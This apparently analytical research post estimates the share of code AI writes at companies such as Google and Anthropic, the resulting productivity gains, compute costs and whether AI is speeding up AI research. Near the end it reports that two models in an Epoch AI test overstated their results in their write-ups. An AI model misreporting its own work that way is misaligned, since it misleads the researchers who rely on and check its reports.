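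Some researchers look for other signs of AI use or search a narrower set of repositories. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) used comments in which programmers mention AI to find 42,792 functions and 9,843 whole files that an AI had probably written. The researchers checked 100 of each by hand. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) relied on signed commits, which it found in 6,699 repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Both collections are useful for studying what AI code is like, but they can't show how common it is because they include only code that carries one of these signs.

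Measurements of AI use can produce false positives when a repository's address starts leading to a different project. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 3,533 active repositories behind software that many other programs depend on. The GitHub address of one, a small, nine-year-old utility, now leads to an unrelated blockchain project because GitHub gave the old name to a new owner. Without a check of the repository's permanent ID, the study would have credited the utility with 3,135 commits and 273 signs of AI from the blockchain project.

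GitClear, which analyzes code for companies, produced the best-known estimate based on commits. It worked with GitKraken, a maker of programming tools, to examine 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. The analysis found that AI had assisted with a quarter of commits, as LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reported in July. Chan describes these as commits in which the analysis could detect AI's involvement. If so, this figure is also a minimum.

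GitClear has better data for some developers. In January, *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) drew on usage records from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code instead of inferring AI use from the code. But it covered 2,172 developer-weeks (a developer-week is one developer's work in one week), a much smaller sample than 623 million changes.

LeadDev also doesn't say whether a quarter was the average share over the whole period or the share at its end. If the share rose steadily from 5% in 2023 and averaged 25%, it would have reached 45% by 2026.

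GitHub can count more directly, since agents open pull requests on its platform. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), 17% of pull requests began with an agent's draft in March 2026 and more than 40% did in September. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, identifies the source as GitHub's annual Octoverse report. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, sells a coding agent and so benefits from the impression that everyone uses one, but it also has the most complete records.

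GitHub attributed 110 million pull requests to agents in September, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that agents opened roughly 18 million of 108 million pull requests in March, and 110 million of at most 275 million in September. The number of other pull requests therefore seems to have grown too, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. Either people were also opening far more of them, or many came from agents that GitHub didn't recognize.

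After an agent drafts a pull request, a person may edit it or a team may reject it. GitHub's 40% therefore measures who starts the work, and it could be higher or lower than AI's share of the merged lines.

### From a quarter to 90%

The best-known outside estimates are around a quarter, while the companies' figures reach 75% at Google and more than 90% at Anthropic. Much of the gap arises because the figures cover different periods. Google announced its 75% in April 2026, while the 26.9% describes the previous winter. DX's result for April to June is 52.7%, which cuts the gap with Google from 48 points to 22. The *Science* study is older than both, and its 29% comes from a time when programmers mainly used autocomplete and chatbots, before the shift to agents that preceded Anthropic's September figure.

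Definitions account for some of the rest. DX excludes code that people have substantially rewritten, while Google requires only that AI generated the code and an engineer approved it. GitClear counts commits, whatever their size. AI's tendency to write at length also raises any share based on lines. DX found that the median pull request grew from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026, and considers AI's wordiness one of the reasons. (DX calls this nearly double, but it is an increase of 64%.)

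Outside studies can also miss AI-assisted code that carries no recognizable sign. If AI helps with 75 of every 100 commits and only a third of those carry a sign, a study that counts signs will report 25%. Nobody has shown that GitClear's method misses that much, but the census of 180 million repositories shows that a careless method can miss far more.

The rest probably reflects real differences between companies. Anthropic and Google build the models, can give their staff as much access as they choose, and employ people who want the tools to succeed. Most companies in DX's sample buy the tools and often have to fit them to old systems. DX suggested in April that most teams hadn't yet adapted to the stronger models released in late 2025, since developers need time to change their habits and learn what they can trust.

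My best guess is that in spring 2026 AI wrote about half of the new code at a typical company that measures this, and between three-quarters and nine-tenths at the companies furthest ahead. The first number is uncertain because it rests mostly on developers' own estimates. Anthropic could improve on it by publishing the spread of results from its customer dashboard, which applies the same matching rule to every company's merged code. It could do this without naming any company. The results would leave out code from rival tools, but unlike current figures, they would all use the same definition.

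## How much more engineers produce when AI writes the code

A company where AI writes 90% of the code does not necessarily produce ten times as much as before. Suppose a programmer at the online shop used to write 100 lines a day. She still does, and Claude now adds another 900. Most of Claude's lines go into reports and small tools that few people use, so each is worth a tenth as much to the shop as one of hers:

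```
before:  100 × 1             = 100
now:     100 × 1 + 900 × 0.1 = 190
```

Claude's share is 90% and the volume of code is ten times what it was, but the value is only 1.9 times as high.

The programmer might also stop typing most of her code. If she writes 10 lines a day and Claude writes 90, Claude's share is again 90%, but the total is still 100 lines, the same as before. She saves time on typing but loses some of it explaining the task and correcting the result, and on a bad day she may lose more than she saves.

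Most companies are probably somewhere between these two cases. Honeycomb, for example, attributed at least 82.6% of its new code to AI in June 2026. If its people had kept writing as much code by hand as before, the total amount of new code would have grown to 5.7 times its old level, but merges on peak weekdays grew to only about 2.5 times their old level. Unless the average change also more than doubled in size, people there now write much less code by hand.

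### Greenblatt's guess and a reader's objection

When Ryan Greenblatt examined Amodei's forecast in October 2025, he guessed how much more useful work people would complete with AI if it wrote 90% of the code. Redwood Research reported that he expected much less than a tenfold productivity gain, and probably less than a twofold one, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of low-value code.

A reader objected in the comments that Greenblatt was counting code that staff commit to the company's repositories, and that good organizations hold developers responsible for what they submit. The reader argued that the gain could be so small only if the quality of committed code had fallen a lot, and would have been surprised by a gain below four.

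The disagreement comes down to what a line of AI code is worth. If people write as much as they did before, a 90% share means nine AI lines for every human one:

```
gain = 1 + 9 × (value of an AI line / value of a human line)
```

If engineers' output less than doubles, a line of AI code must be worth less than a ninth of a human-written line, whereas if output quadruples, it must be worth a third.

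Code review weakens Greenblatt's argument, since reviewers should reject code that is wrong or badly written. But they mainly check whether a change works, so they would approve a well-built page of charts that nobody opens. His guess was also about the models of 2025 and wasn't based on any measurement of his own. The formula stops being useful once people no longer write code by hand, because it gives an infinite gain at 100%, the share Boris Cherny reports for his own work.

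### Amdahl's law

It is easier to estimate the gain from an engineer's time than from lines of code. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speedup when only one part of a process gets faster:

```
S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)
```

Here *p* is the share of the original time that the part took, *s* is how many times faster that part has become, and *S* is the speedup of the whole.

Suppose an engineer spends 30% of their time writing code, or 12 hours of a 40-hour week. If Claude makes this part ten times faster, it takes 1.2 hours and the whole week's work takes 29.2, so the engineer can produce 1.37 times as much in the same time. If the code appeared instantly, the work would still take 28 hours, and the engineer could produce 1.43 times as much. Even a model that wrote 100% of the code couldn't raise output above that unless it also sped up the other work.

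To gain more, the engineer has to hand other work to the AI too. In this invented example, she also spends 10 hours a week on debugging, 6 on testing, 4 on reviewing code and 8 on planning and meetings.

| Work handed to AI | Hours left | p | Greatest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 28 | 30% | 1.4 |
| Also debugging | 18 | 55% | 2.2 |
| Also testing | 12 | 70% | 3.3 |
| Also code review | 8 | 80% | 5.0 |

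Autocomplete could speed up only the first row, whereas coding agents can take on the others too.

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports how the company's own engineers and researchers changed their use of Claude Code within six months. The share that went to building new features rose from 14% to 37%, and the share for designing and planning code rose from 1% to 10%. The number of actions Claude completed before it needed a person rose from about 10 to about 20. Among Claude Code users in general, Anthropic found that debugging's share of sessions fell by nearly half over seven months as people handed over more work from start to finish. An agent that builds a whole feature usually debugs it along the way, so the drop doesn't mean that people went back to debugging code themselves.

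Amdahl's law also helps to interpret what the staff said about their productivity. On average, they used Claude in 59% of their work and reported a gain of 50%. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%. For the work that involved Claude, solving the formula for *s* gives a speedup of about 2.5 in the earlier year and 2.3 in the later one. The averages are too rough for the small drop to mean anything, but they suggest that the gain grew because people used Claude for more of their work, not because it helped them much more with each task.

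### Review grows with the amount of code

The law treats the remaining human work as fixed, but code review takes longer when there is more code to read. The engineer who has handed over everything except review and planning spends 4 hours on review. If Claude writes twice as many lines as she would have for the same task, and she reads them all at her old pace, those 4 hours become 8. Her remaining work rises from 12 hours to 16, and the greatest possible gain falls from 3.3 to 2.5.

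In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck at the company, and cites Amdahl's law to explain it. It reports a similar problem outside engineering, where staff working with Claude come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

Fiona Fung, who manages the team behind Claude Code, made the same point on a podcast in June. In *Anthropic Technical Expert*, Richmond (2026) quotes her as saying that "coding is no longer the bottleneck" and that the question is now how to verify so much code. The company can respond by reviewing code faster, by having AI review it or by accepting that people will read less of it. The Claude Code team's rules for approving changes combine the last two.

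### Eight times as many lines

Anthropic's best-known productivity figure is the number of lines of code an engineer merges per day. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The number was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to about 2.5 times that level by the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

Elsewhere in the same article, Anthropic gives the baseline for the eightfold figure as 2021 to 2025 instead of 2024. Engineers were already merging more in 2025, so eight times the 2021 to 2025 average would be about nine times the 2024 level. This small discrepancy is a reason to treat the eightfold figure as approximate.

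Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The company says it doesn't reward people for how many lines they write, which removes one motive for padding the code. But the number of lines still rises when Claude writes longer code than necessary or when an engineer asks for a tool she would never have bothered to write herself.

Useful work could have grown eightfold only if the tasks that people still do take at most an eighth of the time the whole job used to take. Work that once filled a 40-hour week would have to need no more than five hours of planning, meetings, review and correction. Some engineers may work like this, but it would be surprising if the typical one did.

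### From 8 to 45 in one quarter

According to Europa Press, the stock-market filing puts the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 at more than 45 times the 2024 average. Montoro reported that the filing presents this as evidence that Claude amplifies the work of Anthropic's employees.

Some readers took the number as a measure of productivity. The headline of TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) puts productivity at 45 times its earlier level, but the article reports that Anthropic stresses the number measures volume and not an equivalent productivity gain. If each engineer did 45 times as much useful work, one week would produce about as much as a working year did in 2024.

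The June article's 8 is for the "typical" engineer and the filing's 45 is an average, though both measure code per engineer per day relative to 2024. A few people who run huge numbers of agents can raise an average a long way. For example, suppose ten engineers each merged the same amount in 2024. If nine of them now merge 8 times as much and the tenth merges 378 times as much, the average is 45 times the old level, but the typical engineer is still at 8. Cherny says he manages thousands of agents on some days, which makes an outlier like this believable.

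It is also unclear whose code the company divides by the number of engineers. Richmond reports that Fung said designers and product managers on the Claude Code team check in code too. Claude proposes some changes on its own. If Anthropic counts all this code but divides it only by the number of engineers, the figure per engineer can rise without any engineer doing more.

Even so, much of the jump is probably real growth in volume. The rise from 8 to 45 is about 5.6-fold, and the number of changes Anthropic merged per day rose about sevenfold between May and early September. The two measures don't have to rise together, partly because Anthropic hired more engineers, but the rise in merges makes a large rise in lines per engineer much more plausible.

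According to the filing, Claude also wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of a volume 45 times as large as in 2024, the other 10% would be 4.5 times everything an engineer contributed that year. People who increasingly direct and review Claude's work are surely not typing that much, so either Claude's true share is well above 90%, or most of the rest is automatically generated code and AI code that the company failed to attribute. An engineer who still wrote as much by hand as in 2024 would account for only about 2% of the new volume.

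People also can't be reading the code as they used to. An engineer who spent 4 hours a week on review in 2024 would need 32 hours to read eight times as much at the same pace. Reading 45 times as much would take her 180 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. The growth therefore depended on AI reviewers and on people reading much less of what they merge. Lines per engineer is now an even worse guide to productivity than it was in June, because the number can grow without people paying much attention to whether the code is worth having.

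### What Anthropic's staff say about their output

Anthropic has also asked its employees how much more they get done. This avoids the problem of counting lines of code, but employees may misjudge their own work.

Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and published the study that December. Respondents reported an average productivity gain of 50%, and 14% said Claude had more than doubled their productivity. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. By Amdahl's law, fully delegating a fifth of the work can raise productivity by at most 25%, so much of the reported gain must have come from work that people and Claude did together.

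The averages hid large differences. Most people spent a little less time on each category of task and produced considerably more. Some spent significantly more time when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or work out what code they hadn't written did. A few spent more time because Claude helped them persist with problems they would otherwise have abandoned.

Employees estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. This included documentation, extra tests, interactive dashboards and small repairs that Anthropic calls "papercuts". Such work makes a 50% gain hard to interpret. If an engineer finishes everything she would have done anyway and also builds a dashboard, she has produced more, but the dashboard may not matter much to the company.

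Merged pull requests per engineer per day, a measure that does not depend on anyone's opinion, rose by 67% when Anthropic's engineering organization adopted Claude Code. In the third quarter of 2025, when the survey took place, lines of code per engineer were about 90% above the 2024 level. Lines therefore rose more than pull requests, and pull requests rose more than the productivity people reported. The baselines differ somewhat, but this is the order to expect if pull requests were getting longer and some of the additional ones were less important.

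The respondents may not have been typical. Anthropic recruited them through internal channels and by approaching people directly, so enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. Respondents also relied on memory to compare their productivity with a year earlier.

By March 2026 the reported gain was much higher. Anthropic reported that in a poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so the estimate should exclude extras such as dashboards.

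Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have considered the details of the question or their own biases. Amdahl's law gives another reason for doubt, since a fourfold gain is possible only if the work people still do themselves, including deciding what to try and interpreting the results, takes at most a quarter of the time the whole job originally took.

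The staff's estimates also follow the line counts fairly closely. In the 2025 survey, people reported a 50% gain when lines were up 90%, as if each additional line were worth a little over half an old one. At the same rate, the 5.8-fold volume of early 2026 would correspond to about 3.7 times the earlier output, close to the median answer of four. The additional code may really have been worth about that much. Or people may have judged their output partly by how much code they saw themselves producing, in which case the poll adds little evidence beyond the line counts.

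### Four years of repairs in a month

Anthropic's most impressive example is the cleanup of April 2026, which made more than 800 fixes. Anthropic reported that the engineer who oversaw it estimated a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Four years is roughly 900 working days, or a little more than a day per fix, which is believable for bugs in unfamiliar code.

Adding four years to the engineer's output for April would still be wrong. Anthropic had long deferred the work, presumably because it had better uses for four years of an engineer's time. The estimate measures the labour the fixes would have taken, not their value, which depends on how much trouble the errors were causing customers. But a company that now has time to fix hundreds of neglected bugs has gained something that a comparison of old tasks would miss.

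### What happened when researchers ran trials

A randomized trial can measure a gain without relying on what people believe about their own work. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's models of the time.

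Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. METR found that it made them 19% slower, with a range of uncertainty from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. They had spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions.

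The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools have improved so much. The developers also had unusually little to gain, since they knew their projects so well. In its 2025 study, Anthropic noted that the conditions METR blamed for the slowdown, such as large codebases and much unwritten knowledge, closely matched the kinds of work its own staff preferred not to delegate, so its staff might gain from AI even though METR's developers did not.

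The gap between belief and measurement is harder to dismiss. The developers believed they needed 20% less time, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, but they needed 19% more, which made them 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overestimated their speed by about half. An error of that size would wipe out the 50% gain in Anthropic's 2025 survey and reduce the fourfold gain of March 2026 to about 2.7. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff make the same error, and the rise in merged pull requests suggests that the 2025 gain was at least partly real. But Anthropic itself cited METR's research on overestimated gains when it warned that the poll result might be too high.

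METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. It estimated that developers who had taken part in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI, and that new recruits needed 4% less. The uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect.

METR considered even these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers no longer wanted to take part if it meant doing half their tasks without AI. Others joined but held back the tasks they least wanted to do by hand, which were probably the ones where AI helped most. METR also had trouble measuring how much time developers spent on a task when they ran several agents at once and worked on something else in the meantime. METR decided to change its methods.

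These problems would be worse at Anthropic, where some engineers haven't written code by hand for months. A trial that took Claude away from them would partly measure how out of practice they were.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2024), Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined trials at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a third large, unnamed company. The companies gave randomly chosen developers access to GitHub Copilot, which then worked mainly as autocomplete. Among 4,867 developers, those who used it completed about 26% more tasks, as measured by pull requests, and less experienced developers gained more. The estimate was imprecise, and the amount of work in a pull request varies.

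A gain of 26% fits Amdahl's law, because autocomplete speeds up only the writing of code, and even instant writing would give a gain of 43% in the example above. The 26% figure is a poor guide to the gain from agents, which can take over much more of an engineer's week. For Anthropic's staff in the spring of 2026, a gain of two to three times is a reasonable guess. It allows for some exaggeration in the poll and is well below the increase in lines of code, but it comes from adjusting people's opinions, not from a trial of the models they were using.

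### What the extra output costs

All these figures measure output per person and leave out what the AI costs. That is a serious omission at a company whose staff can use its models without paying retail prices.

Anthropic reports that Claude agents working on a research project in April 2026 ran for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or about $22.50 per agent-hour. The project was in AI safety rather than ordinary programming, so the rate may be quite different for other work. A single agent at that rate is cheap compared with an engineer's salary, but engineers at Anthropic often run many agents at once, which raises the cost.

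Suppose an engineer costs a company $1,000 a day and runs 20 agents for eight hours. At $22.50 an hour each, the agents add $3,600, bringing the total to $4,600 a day. The engineer has to produce 4.6 times as much to keep the cost of each piece of work the same. With the fourfold gain from the March poll, she would produce far more, but each piece of work would cost more than before. A thousand agents at that rate would cost $22,500 an hour.

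Falling prices can change the result quickly. Customers pay 40% less per task with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, according to the company's filing (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). If the 20 agents became 40% cheaper, they would cost $2,160 a day, and the engineer would need to produce only about 3.2 times as much to break even, so a fourfold gain would save money.

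Rijo also reports that employers pay, on average, less than $75 a month for each business user who doesn't write code with Claude. They likely pay much more for people who use agents to write code all day, because an agent rereads files and retries many times during one task. Anthropic had 11,900 customers spending more than $100,000.

Using Claude internally costs Anthropic money, even if its engineers never see a bill, because the same compute could serve paying customers. But an engineer who doesn't have to justify each run has little reason to limit experiments, repeated reviews or tools that may prove useless. This raises both the amount of code and Claude's share of it. A company that pays for every agent would have to be more selective, and might well end up with a lower AI-written share and a better return on its money.

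## What the figure says about the pace of AI research

Rao cited the 90% figure while explaining that Anthropic's current models help build the next ones. If they help a lot, Claude's share of the code matters well beyond Anthropic's productivity, because each improved model can speed up work on its successor, though building a better model takes more than code.

### From code to a better model

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn arithmetic better if it were trained on easy sums before hard ones. She writes a program to reorder the training data, trains one small model on the old order and another on the new one, and compares their scores. If the new order seems to help, she tries it on a larger model, because a change that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The change reaches the next Claude only if it helps the larger model too.

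Claude might cut the programming for an experiment from two days to an hour, but the training runs still need chips. If the team has enough chips for ten such experiments a month and used to have time to program six, it can now run all ten, a gain of about two-thirds. After that, faster programming adds nothing unless the team finds a way to get more out of its chips.

Claude can also help a team run more experiments on the same chips. If it makes the training program run twice as fast, chips that could handle ten experiments can handle twenty. The team can also come up with forty ideas and test only the most promising, but then its progress depends on how well it chooses. Someone has to interpret the scores, because a good score can come from luck or a bug, and a team that trusts such a score will waste computing time on follow-up experiments.

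Writing code can therefore come to take almost no effort without models improving much faster. This happens if chips run short, if researchers choose poor experiments or misread the results, or if their findings don't carry over to large models. Companies also improve their models by training them on more chips, and AI-written code does little to get them those chips sooner.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

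Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts rough numbers on these steps. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. The starting point is effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips:

```
effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers
```

If the new order of sums produced an equally good model with half the training compute, it would be a compute multiplier of two. Cotra estimates that these multipliers would have to grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for capabilities to advance twice as fast through better methods alone. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

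Finding multipliers takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight in a simple economic formula:

```
pace of discovery ∝ √labour × √experiment compute
```

With the same chips, researchers who work four times as fast make discoveries only twice as fast. To find multipliers two to three times as fast, they have to work four to nine times as fast.

In a July analysis published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, also at METR, used the same kind of formula for the step from code to research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code of the same quality, their total output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa presented the conclusion as a personal opinion, and some colleagues disagree with it.

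Together, the two formulas give a rough estimate of the effect on overall progress. If labour speeds up 2.8 times, discovery speeds up about 1.7 times. If better methods normally account for half to two-thirds of progress, as Cotra's first estimate implies, overall progress becomes 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Eight times as much code might therefore make progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The true effect would be smaller if the extra lines are worth less than the old ones, and larger if Claude also helps with the rest of the research.

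Researchers disagree widely about how much faster labour has to become to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the required speedup at around 5 times, or around 8 times under a model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Anthropic's estimate was roughly ten times the gain it had observed, which Redwood Research takes to mean about 40 times. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported in March would be nearly enough if the requirement is 5 times, but far too little if it is 40.

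### Experiments with a fixed goal

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. The new version must pass the same correctness checks as the old one. Claude rewrites the program, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

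Anthropic doesn't train its real models 52 times faster as a result. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting program was, and the company's engineers have presumably removed most of the waste from the programs they use every day. The comparison between models is more useful because they all started from the same program. It shows that within a year, Claude became far better at running experiments to reach a goal that someone else had set and that could be measured by timing the program.

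METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people worked with AI on a similar task. METR randomly assigned each participant either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants had eight working hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had an AI, the study avoided a problem in METR's earlier trial, where some developers refused to work without one. But a single task is a small basis for a general claim, and the design can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

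Claude also ran the whole of the AI safety project that used $18,000 of compute. Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. The lowest expected score was the weak model's own, and the highest was the strong model's after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between these scores in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97%. If the two scores had been 60 and 80, the researchers would have reached about 65 and the agents more than 79.

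The agents worked about ten times as many hours as two people work in a week. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so the project failed at the last step of turning an experiment into a better product.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested Claude's judgment on real research sessions from January to March 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, such as chasing the wrong cause of a crash. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April.

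With 129 moments, chance could move either percentage by about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The 64% is not impressive, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher was known to have gone wrong, and almost any sensible alternative might have won.

As a check, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. This test favored the researchers, just as the first one favored the models. The judge also knew the result of the researcher's step but could only guess what Claude's would have been.

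Anthropic did not publish how often each kind of moment occurs. If one decision in five were a detour and the rest were strong, Mythos Preview would have the better idea about 29% of the time:

```
0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.288
```

Claude's suggestions would beat the researcher's choices half the time only if detours made up about two-thirds of all decisions. A researcher who let Claude make every choice would probably do worse than one who made her own. But a researcher could benefit from asking Claude for a second opinion if she can tell when its suggestion is better than hers.

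### Why Claude leads only 26% of the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

One of Anthropic's own models rated the work on an automation scale. According to Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the post, Claude collaborates at level 3, leads at level 4 and works fully autonomously at level 5. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, 26% was at level 4 and none was at level 5.

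A project may not count as led by AI even if AI writes all of its code. If the researcher with the arithmetic idea has Claude write every line but decides herself what to compare and what the scores mean, she is leading the project. The share of work at level 3 or higher is probably closer to what the code figure measures, since it includes the many tasks in which Claude writes code under a person's direction.

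The share of work Claude leads could also still almost quadruple from 26%. Once Claude writes 95% of the code, even a much better model can raise that figure by only five points. This makes the index more useful than the code figure for tracking automation from now on.

The jump from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how much Claude improved. If Claude was just short of leading many kinds of task in February, a modest improvement could have put it in the lead on all of them by August. Park notes that outsiders would also need to check the judge, for example with another company's model.

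### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The tests above measure what Claude can do, while METR tried to measure whether Anthropic's models were improving faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR accepted free use of Claude for the work but no payment.

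In November 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear right answers, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim because it is not limited to such tasks.

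The main measurement used an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old pace, the last year's progress would have taken about two years.

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. The result also depends on models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

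Anthropic cites another sign of acceleration: the length of tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven. But the three Claude models it gives as examples don't show this acceleration. The length rose more than twentyfold, from four minutes in March 2024 to about an hour and a half a year later, and then eightfold, to twelve hours. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the apparent trend depends heavily on the starting point.

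METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, if so, AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably played a part in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Most of the speedup therefore seems to come from people getting more done with AI.

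Outsiders can't check that explanation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The result surprised METR's own staff, which counts in METR's favor. Mowshowitz reports that they had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A doubling is the best available estimate, but the public has to take much of the case for it on trust.

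### Anthropic's safety threshold

The factor of two also matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of its models, uses it in a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra summarizes it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

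Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not useful for judging the pace of research, but it can determine whether a company has crossed a threshold it set for itself.

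In its stock-market filing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so the company could meet the threshold based on a forecast, before anyone had measured a doubling. Cotra argued from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it.

### When agents had to find the method themselves

Agents have done worse when they had to do research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The paper's technique lets an AI learn from its own earlier mistakes. Despite experiments that cost thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method raised a score from 50 to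 60, the two models would have reached 51.5 and 50.2.

Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. That is a serious fault in a researcher because someone else has to repeat the analysis before the team can use it.

The test was hard because the human method was a published success, and many researchers with the same budget might also have failed to match it. The test also covered only one method. Two newer models came closer to matching it, but they already knew about the method, so they didn't have to invent it.

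The code figure doesn't measure the quality of research ideas. If an agent writes every line of an experiment that leads nowhere, the AI-written share of that experiment's code is still 100%.

Epoch AI's result is compatible with METR's assessment, because an agent that can't finish a project alone can still make a researcher much faster if she chooses the question and notices the mistakes. But the result makes it harder to tell from benchmark scores how much useful work a model can do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI also tried six models on tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of that index.

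### The case that AI will take over the remaining judgment

Anthropic argues that AI research depends less on brilliant ideas than people think. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that. Even if Claude never learned to choose what to work on, a researcher who spent nearly all her time making that choice could direct far more work than before.

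Claude may also learn to choose research directions. Models once failed to explain why a joke is funny and then became good at it, and Anthropic suggests that research taste could improve the same way. Claude's choices at the detours improved within five months, and it now leads a quarter of the work. It might not even need better judgment than a top researcher, because if experiments require few enough resources, trying twenty directions can make up for not knowing which one is best.

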